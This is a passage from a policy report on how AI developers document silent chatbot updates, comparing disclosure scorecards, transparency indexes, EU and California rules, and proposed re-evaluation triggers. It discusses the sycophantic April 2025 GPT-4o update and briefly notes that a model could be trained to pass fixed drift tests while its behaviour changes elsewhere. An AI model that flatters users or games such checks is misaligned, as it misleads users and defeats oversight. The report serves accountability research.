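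Kaplan tested the method on only two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using changes made deliberately. The study didn't cover any provider's updates. It included resistance to user pressure, the tendency closest to sycophancy, only in the preliminary run. The statistics should also apply to a commercial chatbot, but it is unknown how small a change in warmth or candour the method could detect there.

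Using the test on ChatGPT would also be laborious. Kirgis and colleagues copied messages by hand to get 280 replies per model from the app, and those came from only 14 conversations. To catch the next unannounced change, an outsider would have to collect a larger sample before knowing that a change was coming, save every reply and repeat the test regularly. The developer's contract terms would also have to allow benchmarking.

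## How do developers compare when their disclosure is scored?

Outside testing would be easier if developers stated which version of a model was running and which tests they had run on it. Most publish some of this information, but Abraham and Bucknall compared nine developers in August 2026 and found that none let an outsider match a model's reply to a safety report on the same version.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

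The nine developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Abraham and Bucknall asked 29 questions about each one, on topics including version names, changelogs, retirement of old models and safety tests. They also scored seven hosting services on four separate questions. These services, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, run models from several developers.

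One person did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. Where a page had changed or had too little information, the rater consulted archived copies from up to a year earlier. Each score has a supporting link, access date and quotation, for a total of more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores, but did not independently rescore the companies. If every company got zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for a counterexample.

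The maximum is 37 points. Most questions are worth one point, but three that ask for a number of days, such as how much notice customers get before a model's retirement, are worth up to three each, so retirement policy accounts for 12 of the 37 points. Only three points depend directly on whether a changelog covers changes in behaviour, changes relevant to safety and changes to the chatbot, so a company can gain more points by keeping old models available than by describing how its new models talk.

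The average score was 16.4 points. OpenAI got the most, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere's 22 points are a slightly higher share of what it could have earned, because it has no comparable chatbot and two questions did not apply. The answers to individual questions are more useful than these totals for judging how companies record personality changes:

| Does the company... | Yes |
|---|---|
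| keep release notes or a changelog? | 8 of 9 |
| describe behaviour changes in individual models, and not just launches? | 3 of 9 |
| report safety-relevant changes there, such as changes in what a model refuses? | 2 of 9 |
| list which snapshot each alias points to? | 2 of 9 |
| include chatbot updates in its developer changelog? | 1 of 7 |
| disclose which snapshot its chatbot is running? | 0 of 7 |
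| publish numerical safety results? | 7 of 9 |
| name the exact version its safety tests covered? | 1 of 9 |
| let outsiders match the model they are using to a safety report? | 0 of 9 |

Abraham and Bucknall write that four companies document behaviour changes by version, but the score in the same sentence is three of nine. On either count, most companies with a changelog don't use it to record these changes. They found that the companies recorded launches and price changes in much more detail than changes to models already in use.

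Only Mistral got the point for chatbot updates, which required listing them in the developer changelog. OpenAI got no credit on this question because it announces changes to ChatGPT's tone in separate notes for users, often on the day of the change and with a fair description. Those notes are in the right place for users who want to know why ChatGPT sounds different, but developers who read only the changelog will miss them.

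Yes-or-no scores also don't show how often a company does something. Abraham and Bucknall gave OpenAI the point for repeating its safety tests when it updates a model because it re-tests at major releases. OpenAI publishes new results at launches, but for updates between launches since August 2025, it published them weeks late or not at all. The 15 August 2025 update that made GPT-5 warmer was not a major release, so the question covers it but the re-testing that earned the point does not.

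Meta's total is low partly because its API was open only to some developers for parts of the study, so the rater could not check everything. Four of Meta's eight points are for its safety tests, the same number OpenAI earned in that section.

### Which link is missing for GPT-5?

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 to show how a well-documented model can still be impossible to trace. Suppose an auditor is using GPT-5 through the API and wants to know how that model did on OpenAI's safety tests:

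1. The API offers a fixed snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07.
2. OpenAI's system card gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking". These names refer to two lines of models, and OpenAI can use them for a series of versions.
3. Nothing in the card connects either name to the dated snapshot, so the auditor can't tell which snapshot produced the results.

The auditor could make a good guess, because OpenAI published the card on the date in the snapshot's name. But companies often test several candidates before a launch, so the auditor still couldn't tell whether the published scores came from the final one. OpenAI could have made this clear with one sentence naming the snapshot it tested.

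ChatGPT's users had even less information. They saw only the name "GPT-5", which stayed the same when OpenAI changed the model's tone eight days later. Even if the card had named a snapshot, they could not have known whether they were using it.

OpenAI has since begun to identify some tested versions by month or shipping date. This helps readers of the cards, but it probably wouldn't earn the Scorecard's point, which requires a name a developer can use to call that exact version through the API.

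Only Anthropic earned that point, for its Claude Opus 4.7 card. Abraham and Bucknall awarded it in full, though they call the disclosure partial because some of the card's results for dangerous capabilities may come from other internal versions, including ones without the usual safeguards.

### Why a dated name is not proof

An API's reply includes the name of the model that produced it, but the company fills in that name. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and safety classifiers in use are the ones the company tested. A customer who requests gpt-5-2025-08-07 has to trust OpenAI that this model produced the reply.

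This does not mean that companies mislabel their models. A dated name is still useful, because with it the company makes a specific claim that later evidence might contradict.

The hosting services show that stronger identification is possible. Replicate labels each version of a model with a content hash, a code computed from the model's files, so that changing a file changes the code. Someone who tests a model and records its hash can request the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall regard this as a way to verify that the two versions are bit-for-bit identical. That seems slightly too strong, since the customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names. The hash would also not cover a system prompt or filter that a chatbot company adds separately.

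Together AI also discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Hosts often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, which is called quantization and can affect replies. Together runs gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in a compressed format called MXFP4. Groq runs the same weights but doesn't disclose the precision, and none of the other hosts in the study disclosed it either.

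The hosts' total scores don't show these differences. Six of the seven scored three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two. Replicate therefore ties with Microsoft's Azure, although only Replicate uses content hashes.

A model can also remain available from one company after another has retired it. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired command-r-03-2024 on 15 September 2025, and Bedrock's retirement date for it was 338 days later. This gives researchers extra time to compare an old model's manner with its successor's, but they can't confirm that the host's copy behaves as the developer's did, particularly if the host uses its own filters or a different numerical precision.

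### Do companies let outsiders test their models?

An outsider who cannot trace a model to its safety report could instead run new tests on it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have contract terms that may discourage this. Cohere's terms are the most explicit, prohibiting use of the service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services to build competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think this wording could plausibly extend to benchmarking. They gave no point for either kind of term.

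That puts an outright ban and an ambiguous clause in the same category. A university researcher who measures ChatGPT's sycophancy isn't obviously building a competitor, and many researchers, including Chen, Kirgis and their colleagues, have published such studies. The paper's one example of enforcement is a dispute between rivals. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its clause on competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. This shows that companies enforce these clauses, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat independent researchers.

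Still, an unclear clause can deter people who can't risk a legal dispute or losing their account. Someone who plans to test a chatbot every week for a year faces more of this risk than someone who runs one experiment and publishes it. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking by auditors and academics. To qualify, researchers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set period.

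Only Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 have no such restrictions, and none of them scored above the average. Cohere has the highest percentage score in the study and also the most explicit ban on benchmarking.

### Changes after release in the Transparency Index

Companies score much better for documenting updates in a broader comparison. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, ranging from training data to whistleblower protection. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots. Earlier editions appeared in 2023 and 2024, and there seems to be no 2026 edition. The average score in 2025 was 41, down 17 points from the year before, according to the web page of the Stanford research centre behind the Index (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Some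 of that fall may be because Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter and 55 of the 100 were new.

The 13 companies averaged 69% on the eight indicators about how they release and update models, one of the best results in the Index. All of them got the point for a change log. Abraham and Bucknall cite the Index as finding disclosure after deployment to be one of the weakest areas, which is true of information about how people use the models (25% on average) and the models' effects (29%), but not of updates.

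The changelog indicator was easy to satisfy. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which gives the company's answers and the scorers' comments, explains that a company needed "a version-by-version record of new features, fixes, or performance improvements". OpenAI replied that it updated its model release notes "whenever we ship a new snapshot" for all its production models, including its o-series reasoning models. The scorers called this a sufficient changelog.

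OpenAI's answer was wrong about at least one o-series model, because OpenAI deployed an o4-mini update without a release note before withdrawing it on 6 June 2025. The answer quotes an entry dated 10 June, so OpenAI wrote the answer after the withdrawal. The scorers checked that a log existed and had version-by-version entries. To find out whether any entries were missing, they would have needed a separate record of OpenAI's deployments.

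The Index also has an indicator for a versioning protocol, a stated policy on how a company labels, updates and retires its models. Six companies had none: Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. OpenAI got the point by saying that it gave "every model" both a stable alias and a fixed, dated name. But it seems never to have released the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 under a dated name. For this edition, the Index assessed OpenAI's flagship, o3, so its scorers had little reason to examine the model most ChatGPT users were getting.

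*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had already recommended fixing ambiguous names with semantic versioning, a software convention in which each release has a number that shows roughly how much has changed. Under this system, OpenAI might have called the warmer GPT-5 something like 5.0.1, and people could have referred to it without giving a date.

The Index comes closer than the Scorecard to scoring disclosure about personality. One indicator covers the response style a company wants from its model. OpenAI got the point for its Model Spec, which says the model should be objective and kind and express uncertainty where appropriate. OpenAI would have kept the point throughout April 2025, when ChatGPT was flattering users, contrary to the Model Spec.

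Another indicator covers publishing the full text of a system prompt, which the Scorecard leaves out. OpenAI got no point for this. Anthropic got all four points in the model behaviour group, including this one.

The two studies also score OpenAI differently on outside testing. OpenAI got the Index's point for its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers, but not the Scorecard's point for permitting benchmarking. The Index gives the point for a clear policy, even if the policy offers no protection. OpenAI's promise not to sue is part of a programme that pays people for finding security flaws and excludes problems with what a model says, such as hallucinations. The scorers noted that it was unclear whether the promise covered research on the models themselves, so someone measuring flattery could not safely rely on it.

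### How far do the two studies agree?

Eight companies appear in both studies. The last column covers the Index's eight indicators on releases and updates.

| Company | Scorecard, share of possible points | Index, out of 100 | Index, releases and updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 62% | 35 | 63% |
| Anthropic | 54% | 46 | 75% |
| Google | 49% | 41 | 88% |
| DeepSeek | 41% | 32 | 63% |
| Mistral | 41% | 18 | 38% |
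| xAI | 41% | 14 | 50% |
| AI21 | 34% | 66 | 88% |
| Meta | 22% | 31 | 50% |

Total scores on the Index and the Scorecard are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.05. Of the eight companies, AI21 scores highest on the Index and second-lowest on the Scorecard. The results differ partly because the Index gives credit for openness about how a company builds its models, such as where it gets training data, which the Scorecard doesn't cover. The studies also took place about a year apart. A company's overall transparency score is a poor guide to how well it documents updates.

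Disagreement between scorers adds further uncertainty. Two people independently scored every answer in the Index and agreed 89.4% of the time. At the same rate of disagreement, two scorers would differ on about three of the Scorecard's 29 questions for each company. That could change the order of OpenAI, Cohere and Anthropic, which are within three points of each other.

Even careful researchers miss public evidence. Wan and colleagues compared their own search with an AI agent's for six companies. On average, the agent found relevant information the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information the team had found on eight. The team also sent every company its initial scores, and the average score rose by almost ten points after the companies replied, sometimes with new disclosures. Abraham and Bucknall don't describe giving companies a chance to respond to their scores.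 Their extra search for counterexamples makes a zero shared by all companies more reliable than a zero for a single company.

The studies agree more closely on specific practices. Almost every company keeps some kind of changelog, and most publish test results that outsiders can't fully check. In the Index, 12 of 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Only IBM did so for tests of risks. The Scorecard adds that outsiders often couldn't tell which version to run the code on, even when they had it.

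OpenAI stated that the warmer GPT-5 was no more sycophantic than the previous version, but its release note included neither a repeatable test nor a model snapshot to run it on.

The studies also differ on how many companies publish safety results. Seven of the Scorecard's nine companies had published numerical results. In the Index, only four of 13 companies had tested their flagship for risks before release and reported the results at release. Some companies had improved by 2026, but the Index also had a stricter rule on late documentation and did not count results published weeks after release.

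Neither study measures how long companies take to describe updates to models already in use. Abraham and Bucknall suggest future work could track the share of deployed versions with no changelog entry, and compare the number of changes with the number the company describes. To do this, someone would have to monitor the models and their documents continuously, because reading a changelog doesn't show which updates it omits.

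## Why do documents fall behind, and what should trigger a new one?

OpenAI publishes safety scores by launch day when it gives ChatGPT's default model a new version number, but weeks later or not at all when it updates the model under the same number. OpenAI has explained part of this pattern, but outsiders have to infer the rest from what companies do.

### What OpenAI has said

The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI writes system cards for launches. It said in May 2025 that it described its safety testing in cards "for big new launches", and it has mostly kept to that. An update seems to count as a launch only if it has a new version number. If OpenAI had called the warmer model of 15 August 2025 GPT-5.1, it would probably have published a card that day.

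OpenAI also said that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its process for the safety risks it already tracked. It had used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to follow progress, and seldom to block a launch. That explains why it had no sycophancy score for the April 2025 update. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of published figures for the warmer GPT-5, because by then OpenAI had a sycophancy test, said it had run it, and published the conclusion.

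Documents may also fall behind because personality is hard to measure, as OpenAI argued in August 2024. There is still no agreed scale for warmth. That can explain why a document doesn't quantify a personality change, but not why it omits the date or a one-sentence description.

OpenAI said it didn't proactively announce the April update because it expected a "fairly subtle update". A developer has to decide how much to write before it knows how users will react, and it bases that decision on tests and trials that may have missed the problem. If it badly misjudges an update, it will probably also document that update badly. This is a good reason not to leave the decision to the developer's judgement.

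### What outsiders have to infer

The pace of updates explains the absence of red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, better than it explains late test scores. OpenAI announced 13 changes of ChatGPT's default model between 7 August 2025 and 7 October 2026, with a median of 29 days between versions. When it published scores for an update between launches, it took a median of 43 days. But GPT-5.2 came only 29 days after GPT-5.1 and had its scores at launch, so automated tests can evidently be done in that time, although OpenAI may start preparing for a numbered launch earlier. Red teaming is slower, and OpenAI reserves it for frontier models and risky new products.

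Responsibility may also be split between teams. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a Model Behavior team that distrusted the April update and a product team that watched how often people came back. On 12 November 2025 OpenAI published a system card addendum reporting that GPT-5.1 might have become worse on emotional reliance, but the release note it published that day didn't mention this. Perhaps different people wrote the two documents without comparing them. However, OpenAI hasn't said who writes them, and a single team that wanted a cheerful release note would also have left this out.

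Some separation between teams is desirable anyway. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary set of measures for complying with the EU's AI Act, recommends that the executive who monitors risk not also run product development. OpenAI could keep its teams apart and still require every release note to mention any result in the card that got significantly worse.

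Disclosure also has commercial costs. Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist stricter rules because these would mean more compliance spending, more audits and less freedom to update models silently. This is their view of the incentives, and no developer has given it as a reason for a late card. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI published poor results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-6 Luna, but left them out of the release notes, which customers were more likely to read. xAI did much the same with Grok 4.1's sycophancy rate. Commercial pressure may affect where companies publish bad results more than whether they publish them.

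### Should every change get a notice?

Developers have some good reasons to keep notices short. One ChatGPT update can combine many minor training adjustments, and most users would learn nothing from a list of them. Frequent notices could also make the important ones easier to miss. OpenAI's ChatGPT notes have sixteen entries for 29 September 2026, and few people would have read another about slightly warmer replies.

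Gradual rollouts make it hard to give an accurate date for a change. During the staggered rollout of March 2025, an announcement that GPT-4o "has changed" would have been false for most people. A company can easily solve this by saying who gets the update first and when it expects to finish.

Blind trials are a better reason not to announce a change, but only until the trial ends. Even during the trial, a company can say that one is under way, as xAI could have done with Grok 4.1.

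Security is another argument for withholding some details, since the exact wording of a safety instruction or the details of a filter could help someone get around it. California's law and the EU Code both let companies remove sensitive details from what they publish. A company can still say when it changed a filter and that users may see more refusals.

In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic supports mandatory disclosure and argues that developers should publish system cards at deployment and update them if they substantially modify a model. But it wants "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can change as companies learn what works.

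Critics want a record of every version, mainly because nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter. Mitchell and colleagues proposed updating the model card with each release, and Willison wanted GPT-4o's updates in the developer changelog. Similarly, companies that sign the European Commission's Code accept that they can't wait until after a serious incident to start gathering evidence, because the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented". Someone investigating a death or a mental health crisis needs to know which version the person was talking to, perhaps a year after the company replaced it.

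The two sides are partly arguing about different documents. An announcement takes up users' attention, so a company should be selective about what it announces. People look at a log only when they have a question, so notice fatigue is not a good reason to leave changes out of it. Blind trials justify only adding some entries late. DeepSeek's changelog shows that a company can keep a public list of the models behind an alias with very little text.

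### Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers

Even with a log, it is unclear when a company should run new tests or rewrite a card. Most rules use phrases such as "material change", which a developer can interpret to suit itself. Abraham and Bucknall instead propose three triggers, each creating a different duty, but leave the exact thresholds for later.

A capability trigger requires the developer to carry out a full re-evaluation when an update shifts benchmark results beyond a set threshold, significantly changes what the model refuses, or adds a dangerous ability. OpenAI said the April 2025 update improved problem-solving in science and mathematics, so the update might have met this test for reasons unrelated to its flattery. But a full re-evaluation would have concentrated on severe risks, and OpenAI could have completed one without measuring flattery. The 15 August change probably wouldn't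 have met the test, though OpenAI didn't publish comparable scores for the 7 August version, so there is no way to tell whether refusals had changed. This is the most expensive trigger, since it can require outside experts and delay a release, and it would have helped least in these two cases.

A drift trigger requires a developer to update a model's documentation when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move too far from its earlier answers. To measure this, a tester can convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for replies with similar meanings, and compare the old model's embeddings with the new model's. This comparison can show that the replies have changed, but someone has to read them to find out how, for example that they have become more flattering.

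This trigger would probably have caught the April update if the prompts had included people sharing business ideas, poems or grand theories about themselves, but factual questions alone could have missed it. OpenAI would have had to describe the new manner once the trigger detected it, but could still have released the update. In August, the trigger would easily have detected phrases such as "Good question". OpenAI had already described those, so the main gain would have been earlier scores on its existing safety tests. A drift trigger can only detect changes that someone has thought to test for, and the emotional reliance test didn't exist yet.

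The computing cost would be small. To detect a rise in sycophancy from 10% to 15%, a tester needs about 690 independent replies from each version. If replies average 500 tokens and cost $20 per million tokens, an assumed price, the 1,380 replies cost about $14. Tripling the sample to allow for similar prompts raises this to about $41. The main expense is the time people spend writing realistic prompts, checking the grading and explaining the results, but they would have to do most of that work only once.

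Whether an update triggers a new document also depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Suppose the threshold is five percentage points and four updates each raise sycophancy by three. If the developer compares each version with the one before, no update triggers a new document, although the rate rises by 12 points in total. If the developer compares each version with the last one documented, the second update triggers one. This is a practical concern, because GPT-4o's March 2025 version was already sycophantic before the April update made it worse.

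A component trigger applies when a developer changes something around the model, such as its system prompt, filters, routing, tools or computing budget for each answer. The developer must log the change within a fixed period, whether or not it expects anyone to notice. Two of OpenAI's three late notices since June 2025 concerned routing and thinking time, so this trigger would have helped with both. Each entry takes little work, though a large company would need a reliable way to collect changes from many teams.

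On a strict reading, the trigger doesn't cover retraining, because Abraham and Bucknall's list of components leaves out the weights. OpenAI would have had to log the emergency change to the system prompt on 27 April, but not the retrained model that made it necessary. OpenAI didn't disclose how it made GPT-5 warmer in August, and that change would have counted only if it was made through the system prompt or another listed component. Adding the weights to the list would close the gap. OpenAI would then have had to log both changes and say what it had altered, though readers would have learned nothing about flattery from a log entry alone.

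Abraham and Bucknall point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. Those industries change their products much less often than OpenAI updates ChatGPT, which is a reason to reserve full re-evaluation for large changes and use brief log entries for the rest.

### What the rules require when a model changes

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must keep their documentation current throughout a model's life, and the Commission has been able to enforce this with fines since 2 August 2026. The Code of Practice has a chapter on transparency (Future of Life Institute, *Transparency Chapter*) and a stricter one on safety for the most advanced models. The safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that it would apply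 to only about 5 to 15 companies (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*).

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Rule | What calls for a new document | When | Who sees it |
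|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, transparency chapter | Relevant changes, including updated versions of the same model | No fixed deadline for the update | The EU's AI Office on request, and companies building on the model |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Reason to think that the case for the model's risks being acceptable is materially weaker | Before release, if a deliberate change weakens that case; also at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | The AI Office, normally within five business days; sometimes a public summary |
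| SB 53 | A new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" | By deployment | The public |

The transparency chapter comes closest to requiring a record of every version, and developers must keep old documentation for ten years after a model's release. But the chapter only encourages developers to publish that documentation, so a ChatGPT user who wants to know what changed in a recent update can't demand to see it.

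One part of the EU's approach suits personality changes better than OpenAI's own practice. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, explains that a developer's further training of its own model never creates a new model in law. The threshold of one-third of the original computing power applies only to other companies that modify the model. A developer's duty to update its documents therefore doesn't depend on whether it changes the version number.

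### Would a change of tone be enough?

Under the EU's safety chapter, a change of tone alone would almost certainly not require an updated report before release. The chapter does mention material changes in a model's "propensities", including those caused by further post-training. Its list of propensities includes tendencies to hallucinate, to manipulate or deceive, and to depart from human values, though it doesn't name sycophancy. The propensities of a model that has begun to flatter people have plainly changed.

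However, the developer has to update its report before releasing the change only if it undermines the developer's case that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and sycophancy isn't, since the small model Qwen-2.5-7B often adopted users' wrong answers in the tests by Feng and colleagues. The Code also defines harmful manipulation as "strategic" distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. The April update reached a large population, but there is no good evidence that anyone designed its flattery as a strategy.

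Whether the April update should trigger a new document is still arguable. Under the European Commission's Code, companies have to consider risks to public mental health, and an advanced model may be better than a small one at sustaining a delusion over a long conversation. After a model contributes to serious harm to someone's mental health, the company also has to report the incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement.

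The chapter also requires an updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models. The AI Office might therefore learn of a change of tone months after it happened. But a company can skip this update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is about as safe as an accepted reference model, or safer. A marked change of tone could rule out the first exception but probably not the last, because a warmer tone rarely adds to a systemic risk.

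Similarly, the Code requires companies to describe the behaviour they intend only where it could significantly affect systemic risk, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. A decision to make a chatbot warmer would rarely meet that condition.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must explain in a published framework how they decide whether a model qualifies. A company could choose a definition broad enough to cover personality, but it has little reason to, because the law concerns catastrophic risks. These are single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crimes or loss of control. Even if a change of tone qualified, the required report covers matters such as the release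 date, languages, intended uses and catastrophic risk assessments, so a developer could comply fully without mentioning that the model had become more flattering.

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets both sets of rules. The framework gives influence operations and election interference as examples of harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This makes some sense for propaganda campaigns, which depend on what users do with the model, but it is less convincing for sycophancy, which OpenAI can test before release and has tested.

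Both 2025 changes came before SB 53 took effect. The April update also came before the EU rules. The August change came 13 days after those rules began, in a first year when the Commission had promised leniency to companies that adopted the Code. If OpenAI made the same changes today, neither law would clearly require it to tell the public how the model's personality had changed.

### What technology can and can't fix

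Developers could let users choose a fixed version of a chatbot, as API customers already can. They would also have to freeze the system prompt. A novelist could then finish a book with the same model, and anyone who suspected a change could compare the old version with the new one. But running many versions takes computing capacity, and old versions keep their faults. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 did badly in difficult conversations about mental health, so OpenAI had good reason to move people in distress to a newer model. A reasonable compromise would be to keep each version for a few months, replace it sooner if safety requires it, and log every early replacement.

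The easiest improvement is a public alias map, a dated table of which snapshot each name points to. Abraham and Bucknall found one at only two of nine developers. For a chatbot, the map would also need to cover the name in the app's menu. During a gradual rollout, two people can use different versions on the same day, so the date wouldn't be enough to identify the version. The company could solve this by saving a version code with each reply. To protect a blind trial, it could hide the code until the trial ended, then show it in the user's chat history.

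Replicate's content hashes make it harder to change a model unnoticed. A chatbot company could use the same method for its whole product by putting the model's hash, the system prompt, the filter settings and the routing rules into one file and publishing that file's hash. It could keep the file private and add random characters to it so that nobody could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the published hash. In a later dispute, an auditor could recalculate the hash to confirm that the company hadn't changed the file since publishing it.

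The hash wouldn't prove that ChatGPT had used that configuration. It also can't show how much a change matters, because correcting a comma in the prompt changes the hash as completely as retraining the model does. Hashes could therefore help enforce a component trigger, but not a drift trigger.

Drift triggers have a different weakness, which is that a developer who knows which prompts count can train the model to do well on them while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly, or giving qualified outsiders private ones, and admit that neither would eliminate the problem. New questions also make scores harder to compare over time. If measured sycophancy rises from 10% to 15% after the test changes, the model may be more sycophantic or the questions may be harder. The tester can find out by giving the new questions to the old model, but only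 if the developer has kept that model available.
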